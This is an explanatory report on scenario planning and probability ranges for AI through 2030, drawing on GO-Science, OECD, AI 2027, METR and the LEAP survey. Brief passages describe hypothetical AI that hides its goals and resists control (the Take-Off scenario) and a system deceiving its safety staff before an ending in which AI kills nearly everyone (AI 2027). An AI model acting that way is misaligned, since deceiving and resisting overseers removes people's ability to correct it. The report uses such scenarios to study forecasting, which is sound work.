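# Scenario planning and probability ranges for AI developments several years ahead

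## What scenarios, forecasts and probability ranges are

Scenario planning and probabilistic forecasting are two ways to prepare for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future. People write scenarios to help them think, and need not expect them to happen. A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to possible outcomes, so that a planner can see which are likely and how wrong the central estimate might be. Governments, companies and research groups use both methods to plan for artificial intelligence (AI) two to ten years ahead. Informed people disagree widely about how capable AI systems will become over that period.

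Suppose a hypothetical ministry that pays welfare benefits has to decide in 2026 how much AI computing power to contract for 2030, which supplier to use, and how many case workers to train in the meantime. These decisions depend heavily on when an AI system will be able to decide a routine claim from start to finish without a case worker.

One adviser offers a point forecast: 2030. The ministry can size a contract around that, but it has no idea whether 2028 or 2040 would surprise the adviser. A second adviser spreads probability over the possible dates:

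| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 10% | 65% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 90% |
| After 2040, or never | 10% | 100% |

The ministry can now see a 45% chance that the systems will not be ready by the end of 2030, which is a good reason to hesitate before laying off the case workers.

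A third adviser brings a scenario set, which is several contrasting scenarios for the same date, meant to be used together. In one, progress slows, and in 2030 the systems draft letters while people still decide claims. In another, the systems can decide claims, but the courts require an official to sign every refusal, so the ministry needs both the systems and the staff. In the last, the systems work well, but two foreign suppliers ration access to them. The ministry gets no probabilities from the set, but it learns that its contract could fail even if the first adviser has the date right. Court rulings and supplier behaviour are critical uncertainties, meaning factors that strongly affect the outcome and whose direction nobody knows.

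A scenario has to be plausible but need not be likely. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, treats all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible and does not rank them. In this report, a storyline is a single scenario described in detail, step by step through time.

### Reading a probability range

The second adviser's table illustrates most of the statistical vocabulary. The mode is the single most likely value, here 2028. The median has half the probability on each side, and is 2030 here because the running total passes 50% during that year. A probability range is an interval with a stated chance of containing the outcome. The 80% interval here runs from 2028 to 2040, leaving out 10% at each end. It is lopsided because the event could be delayed by decades but cannot happen much sooner than next year. The same adviser could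 honestly say "2028" to a journalist who asks for the most likely year and "2030" to a minister who asks for the median, so comparing one person's mode with another's median can suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist.

A range of estimates differs from a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. If three experts put the chance that an AI development arrives by 2030 at 10%, 50% and 90%, the spread shows only how far they disagree about that probability.

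Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for fifty quantities, about forty of the true values should fall inside them. If only twenty-five do, the forecaster was overconfident and made the ranges too narrow for what they knew. Stating probabilities too close to 0% or 100% is also overconfidence. A single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a fifth of 80% intervals should miss. Calibration is also only part of forecasting skill. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated, but their forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

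Checking calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, find that forecasting of human-level AI lacks such a record. Older fields have longer records, which include large errors. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, reproduced a large and well-respected oil company's 1978 range for world oil demand; by 1984, actual demand was far outside it. He also cited five prominent economic forecasters whose median forecast, in the summer of 1981, was that American output would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It fell by 1.8%. Wack argued that such forecasts are right often enough for people to rely on them, but fail at turning points, when relying on them does the most harm.

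### Risk, deep uncertainty and the span of two to ten years

Pierre Wack, who directed scenario work at the oil company Shell from 1971 to 1981, noticed that its managers would readily stake $5 million or $50 million on an exploratory well without knowing what lay below. They could draw on geological theory and comparisons with similar rock structures, and they could spread the money over many wells. This kind of uncertainty is risk, in which the possible outcomes are known and people can defend the odds. The same managers did not know how to handle uncertainty about what oil-producing governments would do in five years.

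That second question is a case of deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a scenario set from the UK Government Office for Science, uses this distinction to argue for scenarios and adds that more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty. That seems too strong for AI, because tests of new systems do settle some questions, often within months. The ministry's plan depends on those questions, but also on how a court will rule in 2029, which no test in 2026 will show.

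A measure of AI progress helps to show another reason why two to ten years is an awkward distance to forecast. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, which tests AI systems, defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete at a stated success rate. Length here is the time a human expert needs for the task. A 50% time horizon of 12 hours means the agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert 12 hours, however long the agent itself takes.

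*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take people. It reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. In February 2026 the longest horizon was roughly twelve hours, according to figures cited by GO-Science. If the horizon doubles every seven months from then, it will reach about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work, in February 2030. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about 49,000 hours, or close to twenty-five working years, by the same date. Over six months, the two rates would give much closer results.

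Errors in today's measurement matter less than this. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider ones for the newest systems. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that had cut recent values by up to 20%. An error of a factor of two moves the projected date by only one doubling time. The choice of task matters more. In the January note, METR estimated that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times lower than for software, and that figure might be more relevant than the software one to a benefits office that processes claims through old on-screen forms.

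So plain extrapolation stops being reliable within a few years, and planners can't wait for better evidence because they have to make commitments before it arrives. Shell had this problem in the 1960s. Its planning system covered six years, while a new oil facility took about five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off.

### Kahn, Wack and the 1973 oil shock

Scenario planning came out of nuclear strategy. Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017) traces it from American thermonuclear defence projects after the Second World War to corporate planning in the late 1960s. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, usually gets the credit. There had been no wars between nuclear powers from which to count frequencies, so it made some sense to reason through imagined ones. Kahn and Wiener later defined a scenario as an imagined chain of events meant to show what causes what,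 and where somebody could still decide otherwise (cited in Abdelwahed et al.).

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and formed the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to corporations. Shell was an early client, according to *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a history that draws on Wack's papers and British government archives. But Shell changed the methods it adopted. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) describes an American school that came to assign likelihoods to outcomes and a French school that asked what ought to happen. At Shell, Wack and his colleague Ted Newland did neither and required only that a scenario be plausible.

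Shell's first attempts at scenarios failed, by Wack's own account. At Shell's French company, he combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, to produce four scenarios. The strategies they suggested were obvious and contradicted one another. A later set of four scenarios for top management in London was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but the managers could not use it.

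The team then looked for what was already settled, which Wack called predetermined elements. His example was that once monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood will follow downstream within days. For oil, the planners asked how much each exporting country had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. No country had both large reserves and a use for large revenues. Those with the largest reserves had little reason to pump as fast as the West's growing demand required, so a squeeze on supply looked close to certain whatever else happened.

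In September 1972 Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios. The first contained an oil supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The second assumed that enough oil would somehow appear, and was meant to show managers how much they were taking for granted. One of these, the "three miracles" scenario, needed large new finds in every oil province at once. Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance, and even three independent chances of 30% multiply to under 3%. The scenario also needed producers willing to drain their reserves for the consumer's benefit, and no wars or accidents to interrupt supply. Wack reckoned that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios in the following months. He thought afterwards that six scenarios had been far too many. In his second article of 1985, he recalled telling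 another futurist that a set of six was beautifully written and "impenetrable".

The oil embargo began in October 1973, and oil prices quadrupled. Business writers came to treat this episode as the founding success of scenario planning. Shell (2013) claims that its 1973 scenarios brought gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries or choosing not to replace them.

Historians dispute much of this. The disruption came two years before the date in the scenarios, though Wack claimed only that Shell had been ready for the event, not for its timing. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a critical history of the scenarios, mentions a BP study that also foresaw a supply constraint, and Turnbull notes that other companies warned governments too. Wilkinson and Kupers, who both worked at Shell and admire the method, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team and found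 "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than its competitors.

It is less clear whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. Turnbull reports that Fosbrook doubts they affected operations at all, but responds that Wack's papers show some influence on the company. Both Turnbull and *Ghost in a Shell* argue that Shell also used the scenarios to influence governments. The claim about billions relies on Shell's own account. The safest reading is that the exercise made senior managers think through a disruption before it happened.

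### How far apart the views on AI are

Planners now have to allow for very different levels of AI capability by 2030. The GO-Science scenarios of June 2026 range from AI that outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks to AI that outperforms experts at virtually all of them, and GO-Science does not say which is more likely.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, will arrive vary even more. Sarma and colleagues collected figures up to early 2026 in a paper that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. Some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate computing power centred on the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at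 every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt those machines. The survey dates from 2023, so its respondents had not seen any of the systems of the past two years.

Definitions explain part of this. The gap between 2047 and 2116 comes from one survey, and slow adoption alone can hardly explain sixty-nine years, so the respondents were probably also reacting to the wording. Sarma and colleagues note that changing the framing can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and better definitions would not remove that disagreement.

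### What it costs to be ready, and to be wrong

The ministry could both train the case workers and buy the computing power. Suppose each preparation costs £100 million and lacking the right one costs a further £300 million. Preparing for both outcomes costs £200 million, whatever happens. Preparing for automation alone costs £100 million if the systems arrive by 2030 and £400 million if they don't.

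At the second adviser's 55%, the single bet costs £235 million on average, so preparing for both is cheaper. If the chance of arrival is 90%, the single bet averages £130 million and becomes the cheaper choice. The two plans cost the same on average at a probability of two-thirds. An overconfident adviser who says 90% when the evidence supports 55% would therefore lead the ministry to choose the worse plan, and the ministry might not find out until 2030.

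Keeping options open takes time as well as money, because the same officials have to run both programmes. In 1973, Shell's planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil disruption arrived five or fifteen years late, to measure how much the company would regret preparing so early.

The ministry's calculation depends on a probability that somebody can defend. If its experts answer 10%, 50% and 90%, the plan that comes out ahead depends on which expert the ministry believes. It may then prefer a robust plan, one that does acceptably well in many scenarios though it may be the best in none, such as a smaller computing contract with a paid option to expand. The ministry pays for that option even if it never needs the extra capacity.

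## How AI scenarios are built

A robust plan has to hold up across a set of scenarios, so its value depends on how the scenarios were chosen. Writers of AI scenarios usually combine uncertainties on a grid, sort futures by how fast AI improves, or write a single storyline forward from the present.

### Combining uncertainties

GO-Science built its first set of AI scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November, with contributions from more than seventy experts. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which was not released until April 2025, describes the method. The team grouped 27 uncertainties about AI into five critical ones: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. For each, they wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The low outcome for capability is AI that improves gradually and acts only when a person prompts it, and the high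 outcome is an early AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself.

Five uncertainties with two ends each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible futures. That is too many to plan for, and some of them contradict themselves. GO-Science removed the contradictory ones by borrowing from general morphological analysis, a method that the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the mid-twentieth century for problems with many interacting parts. The analyst lists the factors and the states each could take, checks whether each pair of states could exist together, and discards any future that contains an impossible pair.

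A small version that can be worked by hand uses three of the uncertainties in GO-Science's later set: how capable AI is in 2030, how widely organisations adopt it, and how many workers it displaces. Each has a low and a high end, which gives eight futures and twelve pairs to judge.

| | Adoption low | Adoption high | Displacement low | Displacement high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability low | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
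| Capability high | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adoption low | | | yes | **no** |
| Adoption high | | | yes | yes |

GO-Science says in its 2026 report that less capable AI is likely to displace fewer people and that low adoption would limit displacement. The two exclusions turn these remarks into strict rules. Together they rule out three of the eight futures, leaving five.

Both exclusions are debatable. GO-Science adds that even patchy adoption could displace many workers, and one of its own scenarios combines the lowest capability score with a middling score for displacement. Reversing the first exclusion would restore a sixth future, in which everybody uses mediocre AI and many people lose their jobs to it. With five uncertainties that each have two possible outcomes, ruling out one combination of two outcomes removes eight of the 32 futures, so a few such judgements can determine which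 futures planners consider.

A scenario can also pass every pairwise check and still need more explanation than any of its pairs. For example, the combination of high capability, high adoption and low displacement passes every test in the table. But if AI can do most office work and most offices use it, something must be keeping the staff employed. The scenario writer has to add that reason, such as laws that require human sign-off or a shortage of computing power, because it isn't in the table.

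GO-Science cut 32 futures to 13 in this way, and experts then voted for the five that seemed sufficiently diverse and interesting. The team wrote full narratives only after the vote, restoring the detail that the two-ended scales had removed. GO-Science calls those scales an "unrealistically binary simplification". All five narratives share some assumptions, including that frontier models would keep improving for a few years and that a few companies would stay at or near the front. These assumptions serve as Wack's predetermined elements, though the evidence for them is weaker than in his example of rain that has already fallen.

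#### The 2026 update

For its June 2026 scenarios, GO-Science kept the framework but rewrote the evidence and narratives. It added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty because reviewers wanted to separate how widely people use AI from how it affects jobs. Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5, with the ends marking the limits of what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030. A 1 therefore still means systems substantially better than those of 2026 for capability, and widespread use for adoption.

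The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, progress speeds up sharply.

| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1: strong at coding, weak at open-ended work | 5: automated AI research speeds up progress |
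| Distribution and model access | 3: narrow American lead, affordable prices | 2: an American public-private partnership controls the best systems |
| Security | 4: defences generally keep up with attacks | 1: the leading system hides its own goals and resists control |
| Adoption | 1: wide use, little autonomy | 4: rapid use, including in critical systems |
| Labour displacement | 1: mostly junior and routine jobs | 5: unemployment above recession levels |
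| Global cooperation | 3: rivalry without major escalation | 1: an arms race |

The middle pair is more useful to a planner because both scenarios score 3 for capability, so a planner could not tell them apart from a forecast of AI capability alone. In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead, allies agree on safety standards, people stay involved in most tasks and overall unemployment holds steady. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, firms automate whatever staff can do remotely, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. Outcomes can also differ when progress is slower. Open Frontier's AI is no more capable than Slow Burn's, but anyone can download and modify models close to the best available, which spreads the economic gains and makes attacks much harder to contain.

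GO-Science assumes no policy response from the British government in any of its five scenarios, so that departments can test their own policies against them. This is sensible for testing but makes the scenarios less realistic, and GO-Science concedes in its 2024 report that a government doing nothing until 2030 is implausible. The assumption is also hard to maintain within the scenarios. In Augmented Growth, safety standards come from allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, so it is difficult to see how Britain could have played no part in setting them.

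#### Where the grid misleads

The glossary in GO-Science's report recommends that the axes of a scenario set be independent, but the annex describes how each of the report's six uncertainties is tied to others. One unexpected link is that secure systems may displace more workers, because employers feel able to leave them unsupervised.

The consistency check accounts for a link between two outcomes only when the link is strong enough to rule a combination out. Suppose high capability and high displacement each have a 50% chance. If they were unrelated, each of the four combinations would have a 25% chance. If instead high displacement has an 80% chance when capability is high and a 20% chance when it is low, the two matching combinations have a 40% chance each and the two mixed ones 10% each. A planner who gives all four equal attention will spend half of it on the mixed combinations, which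 together have only a 20% chance. A consistency table that records only "yes" or "no" can't correct this, because all four combinations are possible.

Experts voted for the original five scenarios with variety in mind, and GO-Science deliberately left out any largely benign future because policymakers needed difficulties to practise on. Four of the 2026 scenarios descend from that selection. GO-Science added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Unemployment reaches recession levels or worse in two of the five 2026 scenarios, but given how they were chosen, this does not imply a 40% chance.

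Counting can mislead in subtler ways. GO-Science presents continued growth in AI capabilities as a finding that cuts across its scenarios. This may well be true, and GO-Science has evidence for it from outside the scenarios. But the lowest score on the capability scale already stands for better AI than today's, so every scenario built on that scale had to include an increase. GO-Science also presents as a shared finding that the market for frontier AI should remain highly concentrated. Open Frontier contradicts this, since it has many companies and countries competing at the frontier.

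An outright halt in AI progress falls below the lowest score on the 2026 capability scale, so none of the five final scenarios includes one. The five also omit some combinations that the scales allow. GO-Science acknowledges that very capable AI might coexist with low adoption if laws or organisations limited its use, yet every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. The benefits ministry in the previous section, where courts might require an official to sign every refusal, would have to write its own scenario with high capability and low adoption.

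Departments can narrow the set of scenarios further when they adapt it. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability in its own exercise and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This let it concentrate on how the health system would use advanced AI, but it couldn't use the exercise to learn what would happen to a plan if AI turned out less capable than assumed.

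The scores are approximate. Slow Burn, for example, gets a 3 for distribution at the start of its narrative but a 2 in the annex that compares it with its predecessor. The scores work well enough as labels for contrasts, but they aren't suitable for averaging or for use as model inputs.

### Grading by pace

Another way to build a set of scenarios is to vary only the uncertainty that seems to matter most. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), varies the pace of AI progress. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. The scenarios draw on published research up to October 2025, interviews with nine experts, and measured trends.

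The paper gives each scenario a narrative, a causal story, and a historical precedent. In one scenario, progress stalls, as airliner speeds did after 1960, when drag and the sound barrier made speeds much above 500 knots impractical. In another, it slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones. In a third, it continues, as in Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips. In the fourth, it accelerates, like the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing as new techniques arrived. These precedents make the scenarios easy to picture, but they are poor evidence about AI because a writer can find a precedent for almost any curve.

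Hobbs and colleagues used the OECD's AI capability indicators to describe what AI could do at each pace. AI researchers, psychologists and other specialists developed these nine scales, which run from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning roughly human-level performance. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical.

| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
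| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means a system's ability to check its own reasoning and identify gaps in its knowledge. Improving it matters a great deal for unsupervised work, and a single overall score for "AI progress" would hide that.

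#### From trends to task lengths

The paper's Annex D turns the four paces into numbers. It starts with METR's 50% time horizons for several kinds of task and their doubling times. The starting horizon was 137 minutes for software, doubling every seven months, and 1.8 minutes for using a computer by looking at the screen, doubling every four months. Each scenario then changes the doubling time.

| Scenario | Assumption | Software tasks, mid-2030 | Computer use, mid-2030 |
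| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 hours |
| Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Over 1 month |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |

The software figure of 24 days for continued progress can be reconstructed from eight doublings at seven months each, which take 56 months, from late 2025 to mid-2030. Eight doublings turn 137 minutes into about 585 hours, or 24 days of 24 hours each. For a person who works 40 hours a week, that is more than three months, so reading "24 days" as working days understates the figure by a factor of three. The narrative for the same scenario, however, describes tasks that would take a human roughly a month.

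If each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, the doubling times grow from 7 months to 9.1, then 11.8, then 15.4. Only about four and a half doublings fit into the 56 months, so the final task length is a little over two days, about a tenth of what it would be if every doubling took 7 months.

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The gaps are 7 months, 6.3, 5.7 and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to only 70 months. By mid-2030 there would have been about fifteen doublings, which implies tasks of about 45 working years. Little more than a year later, the formula gives tasks of infinite length. The paper reports only "over 1 month", which is sensible because no real process can follow the formula to that point.

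Computer use starts far behind software and stays behind if progress stalls or slows. If progress continues, it overtakes software, only because its measured doubling time, four months, is shorter. Hobbs and colleagues note that the trends outside software are based on less data. The ministry's claims go through old on-screen forms, so what the scenarios imply for it depends almost entirely on whether the four-month figure is right.

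In the OECD paper's stalled scenario, the length of software tasks that AI can complete levels off at about four hours. But the twelve-hour estimate that GO-Science cites dates from February 2026, the month the paper appeared. Progress could still stall, but it would have to be at a higher level than the paper describes.

#### What a scale of speed leaves out

The four main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. Hobbs and colleagues recognize that this assumption may be wrong, so they include two variants of each scenario. "Forgetful AI", for instance, reasons and creates well but hardly learns anything new once in use. "Digital-Only AI" masters office work but remains clumsy with physical objects. These variants are useful because the same average pace of AI progress could affect a hospital and a law firm very differently.

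A scenario that describes only 2030 also leaves out how AI got there. The paper mentions that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. AI could also reach the same capability by 2030 through slow, steady improvement, which would give employers and governments much more time to adjust.

The larger omission in the OECD's scenarios is what follows from AI's capabilities, such as changes to jobs or to relations between states. Investment, regulation and public opinion appear only as possible causes of a faster or slower pace. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, covers both pace and politics. Two of the scenarios, a take-off and a plateau, differ in pace. The other three, an arms race, a diplomatic settlement and dominance by large AI companies, depend more on politics and power.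 A foreign ministry would get more from this set than from the OECD's, but would find it harder to tell which differences between the futures came from the technology and which from the politics.

The OECD and GO-Science scenario sets describe AI capability in very similar ways. This agreement carries some weight, but less than it would if the two exercises were independent, because the people involved overlap. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is listed among GO-Science's outside reviewers and advisers. The UK's AI Security Institute helped to produce the GO-Science update and also employed one of the nine experts whom the OECD interviewed.

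The OECD asked its interviewees what they expected for 2030, and their answers ranged from slowing to continuing progress. All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, and some thought progress could stall or accelerate. Hobbs and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the four scenarios.

### Writing one storyline forward

A storyline specifies much more. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the future of AI as a dated sequence of events, beginning a few months after its publication in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Scott Alexander is a well-known blogger, and their three co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland.

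Kokotajlo had tried the method before. In August 2021 he posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on the online forum LessWrong. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on to 2026. He aimed for the most plausible story he could tell at that level of detail.

*AI 2027* used the same procedure with more people. The team wrote the first period, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, AI companies and sometimes AI systems, and decide turn by turn what to do. More than a hundred people commented on drafts. The exercises are good at revealing moves that a lone writer would miss, such as a government taking over a company's laboratory sooner than the plot requires. They can't show how often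 real governments would do this, because the players know they are in a game.

The numbers come from five supporting forecasts, which cover computing power, when AI will match the best human programmers, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems might acquire, and the security of AI companies against theft. The speed forecast roughly takes the time human researchers would need for the next advance without AI and divides it by how much AI speeds up their work. If AI makes research ten times faster, a step that would take people four years takes under five months. The result is very sensitive to the speed-up, and nobody has observed one close to that large.

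In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems to automate its own research, and China steals one of them. By autumn 2027 the newest system does most of the research, and the company's safety staff find signs that it is deceiving them. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company and the government continue because they fear China, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they go back to systems that people can monitor more easily, and humanity survives, but a small group holds extraordinary power. The authors wrote the race ending first and added the other because they wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so including both does not mean they thought the two were equally likely.

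The fork marks a point where somebody could decide otherwise, which is what Kahn and Wiener wanted from a scenario. Neither a grid nor a scale of speed can show such a point well. The OECD paper lists AI-assisted research as one possible cause of faster progress, whereas *AI 2027* specifies when it starts, how much it helps, and who finds out. This detail makes a storyline much easier to check against later events, but also much more likely to be wrong.

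#### Why the title says 2027

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 for the authors' central estimate. By their own account, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting began and 2028 by publication. Lifland's was several years later still. The authors eventually added a clarifying note to the top of the story.

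The forecast from the ministry's second adviser had a similar gap between mode and median, which a constant yearly chance is enough to produce. Suppose that from 2027 onwards a development has a 20% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. Its chance of arriving is then 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028 (20% of the remaining 80%), 12.8% in 2029 and 10.2% in 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030, so the median is 2030. With a yearly chance of 10%, 2027 would still be the most likely year, but the median would be 2033. "The most likely year is 2027" is therefore a weak claim about timing, because there could still be an 80% or even a 90% chance that the development doesn't arrive that year.

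Forward drafting tends to date events too early for a related reason. If a project has five stages, each with a 70% chance of finishing on schedule and a 30% chance of running a year late, a writer who always chooses the likelier outcome will have every stage finish on time. That is the most probable single course of events, but its probability is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17%. At least one stage runs late in the other 83% of cases, and the median finish is a year later than in the story. The calculation leaves out the chance that some stages finish early, which would make the finish earlier on average, but a complicated project usually has more ways to fall behind than to get ahead.

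The same multiplication applies to everything else in the plot. If each of ten events has a 90% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. Each added detail, such as a named company, a stolen model or a committee vote, makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true as written. Readers can easily mistake a story that is easy to imagine for a likely one, particularly when the text gives months and percentages.

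Scenario sets also have this weakness, but to a lesser degree. GO-Science's Transformation Economy puts freely available models about 18 months behind the best ones, and both that scenario and Take-Off have exactly half of displaced workers finding new jobs, although their displacement scores differ. Such figures help a reader picture the future, and a planner can vary them freely. In *AI 2027*, the plot depends on many of the figures, so changing one may mean rewriting what follows. The story also gives no ranges for its dates, so the ministry would have to consult the supporting forecasts to see how far any of them might slip.

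## How probability ranges for AI progress are produced

The supporting forecasts for *AI 2027* give ranges for the dates in its story. Forecasters produce such ranges by surveying people, extending a measured trend, or simulating the future many times with uncertain inputs. These methods overlap in practice, because experts look at trends before they answer a survey, and someone has to use judgment to choose a simulation's inputs.

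### Asking people for percentiles

A researcher who wants a range for a date can fix the probabilities and ask for years. By what year does the respondent see a 10% chance of the event, a 50% chance and a 90% chance? The answers are the respondent's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the outer two enclose an 80% range. The researcher can also fix the years and ask how likely the event is by each one. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a repeated survey of AI researchers, gives each version to half of its respondents, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

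Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers to get a probability for any year. Earlier analyses of this survey used the gamma distribution, which can match two of a person's answers exactly but usually not all three. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with ones that pass through every answer, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

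Probability ranges depend heavily on how analysts combine individual forecasts. Averaging the years people give does not work. When researchers gave the number of years until a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000, because a few people wrote enormous numbers. Analysts therefore usually combine the probabilities people give for the event happening by each year. If three people put the chance of an event by 2040 at 1%, 2% and 60%, the mean is 21% and the median is 2%. The mean suits a planner who thinks any of the three could be right, because the median would still be 2% if the highest estimate were 6% instead of 60%.

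Neither method distinguishes well between small probabilities. The geometric mean of odds does, combining 0.1% and 10% into 1%, where the ordinary mean gives 5%. But many respondents to this survey answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can push the combined figure to the same value. Adamczewski chose the median, which gave a narrower distribution than the mean in every case he plotted, but said he had very low confidence in the choice.

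### Who answers, and how the questions resolve

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The survey also included 60 superforecasters, people chosen for accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public.

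People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who decline. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the invited group but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences and found that the aggregate results barely changed. This is reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for differences that were not recorded.

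Each question comes with background data and a rule for settling it. The institute settles questions with reliable data when they are available. Otherwise, panellists will give their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date, so some of the panel's forecasts will be judged against its own estimates.

The institute offers prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules under which honesty is the best strategy. LEAP usually asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a quantity. For the 25th, the scoring rule deducts 0.75 for each point the forecast is too high and 0.25 for each point it is too low. An expert who raises her answer by a point therefore loses 0.75 if the outcome is below her original answer and gains 0.25 if it is above the new one. Her expected loss and gain are equal when she sees a one-in-four chance of the outcome falling below her answer, which is the definition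 of a 25th percentile. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can still tempt people to exaggerate.

### What the panel's median hides

The median LEAP expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Murphy and colleagues report three ranges around that figure.

| What the range describes | Range |
| --- | --- |
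| The middle half of the experts' own medians | 9% to 30% |
| The median of their 25th percentiles to the median of their 75th | 9% to 28% |
| The middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% |

The 9% to 30% range measures disagreement among the experts, and the 9% to 28% range gives a rough idea of how unsure a typical expert is. Only the pooled distribution reflects both. To build it, Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's answers, then repeatedly picked an expert at random and drew an outcome from that expert's curve. The pooled distribution gives a wider range, but it is still a 50% range, so according to the panel's combined forecasts the outcome is as likely to fall outside it as inside.

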